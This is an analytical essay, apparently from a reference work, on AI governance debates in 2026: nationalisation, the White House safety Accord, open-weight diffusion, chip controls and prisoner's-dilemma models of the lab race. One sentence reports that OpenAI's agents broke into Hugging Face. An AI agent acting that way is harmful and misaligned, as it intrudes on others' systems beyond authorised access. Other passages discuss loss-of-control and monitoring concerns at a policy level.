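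Schneier and Sanders expect the labs to struggle because open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind, which undermines the rest of their reasoning. If that is true, owning OpenAI and Anthropic would give the public a useful service but little control over AI. A better safety argument is that a single public owner of all the leading American labs could stop a dangerous training run without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake it. Voters could also remove the people in charge.

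The main argument against nationalisation is that it would combine the most capable AI with the state's army, police and intelligence agencies. A nationalised Anthropic could hardly have refused Hegseth in February. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to oversee the new laboratories, but officials who answer to the president run most federal agencies day to day, and legislators often learn of decisions late. Nationalisation would also remove the second veto that Bostrom valued in private ownership.

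Staffing is a more practical difficulty. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers in line with the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. Many might move to a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. Losing them matters less if the private labs have already failed, as the proposal assumes, and much more if the government seizes a thriving company.

Public shareholdings are a milder option. Schneier and Sanders mention proposals for the federal government to put some of the labs' stock in a national investment fund, or to redistribute some of the labs' revenue to taxpayers. Puresource News, a minor site, reported that Trump was interested in discussing government stakes with the heads of AI companies, though this is weak evidence of a policy.

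A government shareholding in AI companies would spread some of the wealth from AI without putting officials in charge of the models. But it would give the government a financial reason to be lenient about safety rules that would lower the companies' value. Voting shares would also give the state another way to influence the labs. Non-voting shares would avoid that, but they would not change who controls AI.

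### The White House Accord

Four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, even though the same administration had excluded it from military contracts. The signatories promised technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor them, an external auditor and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary.

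In early December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company has to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each has to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

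The vice president presented the Accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An earlier voluntary framework gives the government a more direct role. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release and receive intellectual property protection in return, and that the White House reviewed the framework with four labs in August.

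Critics call this kind of arrangement regulatory capture for two reasons. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that the largest labs are presenting themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and that smaller competitors will struggle with compliance costs that large ones can easily absorb. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition.

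This objection applies only weakly to the Accord for now, because a small company that hasn't signed it has nothing to comply with. The objection would be much stronger if the government made the Accord binding, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even then, compliance costs alone wouldn't prove regulatory capture, since a rule can burden small firms and still be necessary. Exempting less capable models, as Hassabis proposed for his standards body, would help.

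The other complaint, which seems more serious, is that the rules will be too weak. The companies hire their own auditors, set their own minimum standards and can leave without penalty. A government that accepts these promises may feel less pressure to pass a law. The critics will have good evidence of capture if the signatories cite the Accord as a reason to block or weaken compulsory audits like those in Illinois, but they will have been too pessimistic if the Accord's audits become a model for such laws.

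### The other side of the partnership

Any partnership also depends on what officials want from it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policy experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The team invited 350 people through professional networks and their recommendations, so the results don't represent officials in general. People who already worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, supported the work.

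The respondents were much less supportive of unlimited military use than the Pentagon was in its negotiations. From a list of possible red lines, 96% chose human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation had 56% support, and a red line on AI in mass surveillance had the least support, at 52%. Small majorities therefore favoured roughly the same two limits as Anthropic. But the survey asked which limits respondents would propose, and someone could support both while agreeing with Thayer that a supplier should not impose them. The respondents also answered after the dispute had become public, so some may have been taking sides in it.

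Many respondents also worried about companies capturing the government, which they said in written answers lacked the technical expertise to check what companies told it. One said that policymakers could become "overly reliant on industry claims", which would let companies put profit before the public interest. Several preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They feared that such a project would make the government more dependent on a few firms and give those firms more power over it, although people usually imagine it as the state taking charge of the labs.

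This makes government testing look more valuable than the Accord's private audits. Roughly three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective at reducing catastrophic risks, a larger share than for any other measure. They also widely agreed that the government couldn't yet verify AI systems on its own. A testing agreement does little to restrain a lab if officials need the lab to interpret the results.

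The respondents disagreed about how cautious the state should be once it had that expertise. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Someone who wants state control as a way to slow AI down can't count on these practitioners to slow it.

Legislation could settle part of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon, since elected representatives would set the limits instead of a company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that within a few months of the dispute, members of Congress introduced three bills to write Anthropic's restrictions into federal law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure, a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

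## The belief that AI will spread anyway: open weights or control at the source

A law passed in Washington doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing or anyone who has already downloaded a model. People who believe the spread of AI is inevitable see this as the main weakness of any plan that relies on one government or company to control it. But "inevitable" can refer to three separate claims, which support different measures: that somebody will build AGI, that AGI will spread once it exists, and that nobody can change when it arrives.

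| Claim | What it gives people a reason to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build AGI | Prepare for it, or try to build it first | Who will have it, and how soon |
| AGI will spread once it exists | Strengthen defences everywhere, and rely less on secrecy | How fast it will spread, and whether a delay is worth having |
| Nobody can change when AGI arrives | Give up on pauses and on attempts to slow development | Whether the first developer should share it |

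In 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible. About half of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also called AGI inevitable, but someone who believes that can still think governments could delay it by ten years.

The second claim depends heavily on how fast AI spreads. Someone who expects every capability to reach everyone within five years may still want a two-year delay if hospitals could use the time to fix their software. In the small model earlier in this reference, the certainty that a capability will spread favours releasing it only if delay doesn't help defenders.

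### Six ways that capabilities spread

Of the routes by which AI spreads, published research is the easiest for a lab to close on its own side, since it can stop publishing, as Sutskever proposed in 2016. But American labs can't hide what Chinese labs publish. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised a technical report on the design, training and evaluation of its Kimi K3 model. It also said it had contributed code to vLLM, a free program for serving AI models, so that the model would run efficiently.

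*Independent discovery* is the hardest route to slow. Kimi K3 uses two of Moonshot's own designs for moving information through a model. Moonshot estimates that these, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. If that is roughly right, a lab short of chips can make up part of the shortage with new ideas.

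*Staff who change jobs* take ideas with them. A lab can limit what each employee knows, but this slows its own work. Governments could restrict job changes, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Public evidence about how ideas spread this way is mostly anecdotal, so it's hard to say how much difference such restrictions would make.

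Evidence about *theft* is also thin, because victims seldom publish the details and successful thieves have reason to stay quiet. Better security should slow theft, and it is probably where a government can help a lab most. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei quoted Vice President Vance's charge that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI", but he didn't estimate how much they had gained.

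*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Amodei wrote that this takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thought it could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Labs can close suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer may ask, but they can't stop distillation entirely while they sell answers to the public.

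A lab may also be able to influence which abilities spread through distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. That could be the case if American models refused to write exploits, leaving few answers to copy. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, based K3's cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

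Open weights spread a capability fastest, and a single company can decide to release them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers that use language models, found open-weight models in 87.2% of the 2026 papers that used several model families. A few developers supplied most of them. In papers that used only one family, Alibaba's Qwen made up about half of the open-weight choices, and all Chinese models, including Qwen, made up about 60%.

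This route therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release their models. They could change their minds, or the Chinese government could order them to stop, but nobody could take back the models they have already released. The US government can restrict how American companies use Chinese models, but it can't stop Chinese companies from publishing them.

Even when a model's weights are open, not everyone can run it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, far more than a home computer has. People without that hardware have to rent it or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and that company can monitor its customers.

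### Chips and the size of the lead

A lab that steals, copies or rediscovers a method still needs computing power to train a large model with it. Controls on chip exports could therefore slow rivals almost regardless of how they learned the method. Amodei supports the controls, and so does Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and disagrees with him about much else. Zuckerberg wrote that the controls had succeeded in slowing foreign labs. Both men run companies that compete with those labs, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems.

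The available measurements are inconclusive. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap narrowed while the United States was restricting chip exports to China. It might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, and Amodei says that smuggling has weakened them.

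A more recent comparison shows the best closed model well ahead of open-weight ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested how well various models found errors in research papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, against 51.5% for the best open-weight model and 48.8% for Kimi K3. Six open-weight models together found 526 distinct errors, fewer than the 555 that Astra found alone. The test included the developers' own open-weight model, K2-Horizon, so they had no obvious reason to favor a closed one.

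These results are compatible with rapid spread. Astra is newer than K3, and open models could reach its present level within months while OpenAI moves further ahead. People who fear that criminals will get a particular capability should care about how long it takes to spread, while those who fear that one country will dominate the others should care more about whether the leader stays ahead.

### What Kimi K3 changed

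In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. American AI leaders and policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of a lag of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by the 27th. On launch day, developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broader ranking of text models. Moonshot said, however, that K3 still trailed Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overall. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (roughly, pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable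 5.

An American lab that withheld a model about as good as K3 would now do little to keep that level of capability from others. Before K3, one could still argue that open models were too far behind to matter much for the most dangerous uses.

Before K3, people had mostly argued about whether American labs should publish their weights. With K3, a Chinese lab had made that decision, and Washington had to decide whether American companies could use Chinese weights. The White House reportedly considered making those companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). The technology industry's campaign for open weights was a reaction to K3 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*).

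K3 is much weaker evidence for the other two claims about inevitability. It showed that a capability could spread within months of first appearing, but it didn't show that someone will build AGI or that governments couldn't delay it. One release also doesn't show that Chinese labs will keep publishing their best models as the models become more powerful.

### Huang and the open-weights letter

In his first post on X, on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang predicted that AI would "be built by every country", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* (2026). He also shared Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's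 lonely island* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, as Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories feared that the gains from AI would be "concentrated in a few hands". They thought relying on a few closed models was unsafe, because each would be a single point of failure and could fail in ways that outsiders couldn't detect. They wanted policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that some ways of extracting value from closed models were unlawful.

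Huang predicts in his post that AI will spread, but the letter depends much less on such a prediction. Its signatories wrote that a strong AI ecosystem is "not a foregone conclusion" and asked policymakers to help create it. They did warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, which assumes that other countries will keep developing AI without the United States.

They admitted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is fairly convincing for software, where a defender can use a model to find and fix flaws, though a small hospital may take much longer to install a fix than an attacker takes to exploit the flaw.

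Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want AI to spread. Huang said that with more use, "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers".

### Zuckerberg on wide access

Four days later, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He treated the arrival of superintelligence as certain but its spread as undecided, since access would not be in question if everyone was bound to get it.

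He explained his reasoning on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He feared that a few people, companies or governments, or an AI itself, would have sole control of superintelligence. He thought the most dangerous case was a lab that trained powerful models and kept them to itself. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

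The example works because a lawsuit has two sides with similar tools and a judge between them. The comparison fits the release of a virus much less well, because a victim with an equally capable AI still has to wait for a vaccine. Zuckerberg was more cautious about biology and admitted that history offers little guidance there. He wanted governments to apply control at the source to harmful materials, by limiting their production and distribution, and not to models, because he expected physical components to be easier to control than knowledge.

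Zuckerberg also wrote that innovations in AI are "quickly copied and absorbed within months", which seems to conflict with his fear of concentration. If rivals can copy innovations that quickly, a lab that keeps its best model to itself won't have a monopoly for long.

He partly resolves the conflict when he discusses AI that improves itself. He wrote that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. His fear of a monopoly makes most sense if rivals can no longer copy advances fast enough to keep up. But that possibility also weakens his remedy, since billions of personal assistants might not restrain a system that much stronger. He proposed that companies build so much computing capacity that people would still direct most of it.

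He most strongly backed wide access to AI assistants, free or as cheap as possible, which Meta would run on its own computers. Users wouldn't get the weights, and Meta could still change or withdraw the model. He opposed restrictions on open models and said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", a much weaker commitment than publishing all of them. He also wanted labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the public got access.

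Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had treated AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg does discuss loss of control, but his answer is mostly a balance of power between many AIs. Such a balance fails if the AIs share a flaw, as Bostrom pointed out when OpenAI's founders proposed something similar.

### Amodei on testing, chips and distillation

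In his statement of 27 July, Amodei predicted that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". This is close to the opposite of the belief that AI will spread anyway, because it would mean that the United States can decide how far the strongest capabilities spread.

His main fear was that an authoritarian state would overtake the United States, so he supported chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Whether a Chinese lab published its weights mattered little to that fear. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models or that the models themselves would be badly aligned, and for that reason he wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

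He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither fear, because criminals and hostile armies would keep using them. He said it would also protect American AI companies from competition.

He disagreed with the letter's signatories about who benefits from access. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond even if all went well. The signatories had argued mainly from cybersecurity, so the two sides were partly discussing different dangers. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

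He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without China, a rule like the one Hassabis proposed for models sold in America could keep an untested model off the market there, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

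### Who fears concentration?

Axios called the manifestos "competing theories of danger". In its reading, Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI and weaken America, while Amodei and his allies worry that powerful capabilities will spread too fast to contain.

The original texts support the first half of this reading well. The letter's signatories and Zuckerberg repeatedly warned about a few providers or institutions controlling AI, and they also worried about losing American leadership.

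The second half fits only Amodei's secondary concern. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will gain permanent military superiority, which is also a fear of concentrated power. Spread matters here because chips and distilled answers could help one particular state get ahead. So Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang's co-signatories all feared concentrated power, but Amodei was most afraid of a hostile state holding it, while the others worried more about a handful of AI companies.

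People can therefore support open weights without believing that AI will inevitably spread. The two views even conflict somewhat, since anyone certain that AI will spread has little reason to fear that a few companies will keep it to themselves. In the manifestos, the case for open weights rested mainly on the belief that AI might not spread unless governments and companies helped it spread, whereas the table of theories in the first section paired open weights with inevitable diffusion.

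The belief that AI will spread anyway does support a narrower argument, that restrictions in one country won't stop other countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that penalising open models in the US would give other countries the lead in them. This is a good reason to doubt a purely American ban, but not a good reason to reject testing that other countries might join, or chip controls, which are meant to work abroad.

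### How people make AI seem inevitable

Three studies used documents to examine how people talk about inevitability. In the first, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people, many of them from the technology industry, gave a total of 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme.

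One of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concluded that believing AI was inevitable had led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow or meaningfully shape it.

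The quotations show that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators got the idea from the executives. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Blumenthal's remark was also a forecast about a competitive industry with few rules, which is closer to the idea of a race without a driver than to the belief that AI will spread anyway. He still supported regulation, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. He seems to have ruled out a pause because of his belief, but not strict rules.

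Leach also noticed a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Executives described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims could be true if regulation slowed AI only in America, but executives would need separate evidence for that claim about where AI will develop.

In the second study, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts from three opposed camps, written by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They asked the same questions of each text, including whether it presented AI's development as inevitable or as something people could shape, and found determinism in all of them.

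None of the three claimed that people can't affect the timing of AI. MIRI wants a global off-switch, which would make no sense if people had no influence, and Andreessen attacks regulation because he thinks it slows AI down. The study covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how common these views are. Oldenburg and Papyshev also left open whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

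The third study, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), traces arguments about AI's future through the writings of well-known authors. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that we could be more certain that a technological "singularity" was coming than of how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but held that newer technologies replace it fast enough to keep overall progress exponential. In 2021 Altman called the resulting future "unstoppable".

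Fisher and Severini argue that this way of thinking also influenced more cautious writers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. But people who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer such surveys, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised.

The sceptics' record is no better. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who criticised Kurzweil's curves, expected internet use in the United States to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since reached about 92%. Some of the economists' doubts also look weaker now. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI which learns from humans won't outperform them, but two years later OpenAI's Astra made progress on open mathematical problems. That makes AGI look more feasible but not inevitable,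 because companies and governments can still decide not to build it, even if it is technically possible.

### Does calling it inevitable make it so?

Fisher and Severini worry mainly that the belief can be self-fulfilling. If states and companies are convinced that somebody will build AGI, each has a strong reason to be first, and their efforts bring it about. AI can spread the same way, when two labs each publish because they expect the other to.

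The usual reply is that it is prudent to plan for what will probably happen. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Amodei's statement, argued that restricting access won't keep sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities, so institutions have to adapt to a world where powerful AI is widely available. Anyone who doesn't plan for this may have no defences when the restrictions fail.

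Both arguments are right, but about different actions. Repairing critical software, speeding up vaccine development and controlling dangerous materials are useful whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, and they don't make it spread faster. But developers who publish weights because they expect somebody else to do so soon can help cause the spread they expect, just as bank customers who withdraw their savings because they expect a run help to cause one. This is especially true of a model that nobody else can match, because the developer's decision then largely determines how soon everyone else gets it.

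## The belief that no one is in control: competition and the call for a shared brake

Labs can speed each other up in much the same way. Each keeps going because it expects the others to, and together they reach a pace that none of them chose. People who believe no one controls this race tend to think it matters little who runs a lab or what is in its charter, and they usually want a brake that slows every lab at once.

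### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the usual name for this belief. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two labs each choose between slowing down and continuing at full speed. The illustrative payoffs below combine commercial success with safety, and higher numbers are better.

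| | Lab B slows | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A gets more by continuing whether B slows (8 rather than 6) or continues (3 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had slowed.

Promises alone don't help, because each lab still gains 2 by breaking its promise. A penalty works if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, any penalty above 4 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which is useful between countries, since no court could make the United States or China pay a huge fine.

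Countries and labs can also punish a cheat by ending the deal. Suppose the payoffs recur every month and each lab slows only as long as it sees the other slowing. A lab that cheats for one month before its rival notices gets 8 that month and 3 every month after. After two months it has 11, compared with 12 if it had kept its word. If the rival takes six months to notice, the cheat has 48 instead of 36, and this advantage takes another four months to disappear. The threat is worthless if six months is long enough for the cheat's AI to start improving itself and leave everyone else behind. People who expect a very fast takeoff therefore have the least reason to trust this threat to enforce a brake, even though they have the most reason to want one.

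### When the dilemma is the wrong model

Racing may also endanger the lab that does it, for instance if the lab loses control of its own AI. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff for continuing alone from 8 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same if we assume that one more racer adds little danger when a rival is already racing. Each lab now prefers to slow if the other slows, and to continue if the other continues. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. A lab should slow if it thinks its rival has more than a two-thirds chance of slowing.

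The remedy depends on which model applies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knows its rival will slow still gains by continuing, so somebody has to penalise it for doing so. In a stag hunt, a lab that knows its rival will slow does better by slowing too, so it needs no penalty. A public statement by employees of rival labs could therefore help quite a lot in a stag hunt but hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma.

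If racing adds more than 2 to a lab's own danger whatever its rival does, the lab should slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related argument about spending in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought all the labs were investing far too little in alignment and safety, and that moving resources there would be "selfishly good" for each of them. If he is right, competition doesn't explain the underinvestment, and the labs may be misjudging their own interests.

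Someone who thinks the danger is small also faces no dilemma. That person would prefer both labs to continue rather than slow, and would see a shared brake as a pure loss. The dilemma thus depends on beliefs about danger as well as about who controls the pace.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

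The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't say how fast would be too fast, who should decide when to use the tools, or what would happen to a company that refused. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support it.

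Nate Soares of MIRI accused them of understating the danger. He objected that they had called a good outcome from AI "not guaranteed" when some experts put the chance of it destroying civilisation above 90%. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

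*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the list of signatories from the statement's website on the day the statement appeared. The list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. It grew to 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison noticed that Ilya Sutskever had joined. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the first day, which suggests that the organisers had gathered most of the support beforehand.

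| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared slightly later signature counts with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind.

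These are small minorities, so we can't infer from the statement what most employees think. Many employees who didn't sign may never have seen it, or may have agreed but worried about their jobs. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, who have far more influence over the pace of development than an average employee. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. A brake that left out one frontier lab would give the others a reason to keep going.

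### Whom the signatories fear and trust

Seventy signatories, only 6% of the list, left public comments in akrolsmir's copy. The comments therefore can't show how common each opinion was, but they show how much the signatories disagreed about who should be in control.

| Whom the signatory fears or trusts | Signatory | What the signatory wrote, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fears competition between labs | Swante Scholz, Google | Google may be contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely |
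| Trusts labs to make a start | John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Labs should begin designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved |
| Fears a race with China | Alex Zhao, OpenAI | American labs could coordinate, but rivalry with China could lead to terrible risks |
| Fears that rivals won't slow | Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow while competitors advance |
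| Trusts China to cooperate | Michael Thiessen, Google | China has shown a desire to work together on safety, so others should accept |
| Trusts the US government | Praneet Rathi, Anthropic | An elected government has a crucial role in running the coordination |
| Fears governments | Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI | Any government might misuse such a powerful technology, though governments need to understand it |
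| Fears whoever controls the brake | Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many plans for a pause would put AI in a few hands, so a better design should begin early |
| Fears hidden models | Brandon Houghton, OpenAI | Rules for public models alone could push the best AI into private systems for a select few |

Rathi and Krisciunas have nearly opposite views of the state, but both asked the US government for help. Moore's condition, that the United States keep its lead, could easily conflict with Thiessen's hope of working with China. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an international effort that wasn't tied to any single country or organisation, which is hard to combine with any American lead.

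The signatories could all sign because they had asked for tools without saying who would use them. They also largely believed that nobody currently controlled the pace of AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching explosion in AI ability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone. Naming who would operate the brake would probably have lost some of the signatories. Josh Achiam, who had objected in 2018 to Musk's plan to race for AGI, already hoped that the tools wouldn't be "expansive or excessive".

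The signatories also disagreed about how dangerous the pace of AI development was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think it was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis. Some sceptics of slowing AI down therefore have a reason to support preparing for it.

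Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more transparency, as a first step, about frontier training and how labs use their models internally, because the public and policymakers can't decide how fast AI should advance without seeing how fast it is advancing. He didn't think transparency would be enough to solve an international race.

Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at every lab knew that the others also wanted to slow down. Schulman signed partly for this reason too. Both seem to have been thinking of something closer to a stag hunt, while Gao's remark that nobody will stop alone fits either model.

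### From an option to a speed limit

The idea of a joint pause is several years old. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that labs stop together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It also cited Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, in which 93% of respondents thought a lab should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though pausing while competitors continue is much harder than agreeing that a lab should pause.

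On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

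The labs had a legal reason to involve the government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned this obstacle in her comment on the statement. The labs also needed somebody to check on them. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down on its own, and that labs want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone.

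The appeals became more urgent in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because the company and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might not be able to control. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but still thought Anthropic was trying its best.

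All three had signed the July statement. Coxon decided that taking part in the race was wrong, while the other two kept their jobs and argued for changing it. Their shared belief that competition was driving the labs doesn't explain this difference. A researcher may leave for moral reasons even while believing that a replacement will do the same work.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. In the payoff table, this amounts to valuing slowing alone at far below 1. This is a strong argument against an American pause that China doesn't join, but not against a joint pause that each country can verify. Verification would have to be excellent, because being deceived would be so damaging.

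### Amodei's waiting period

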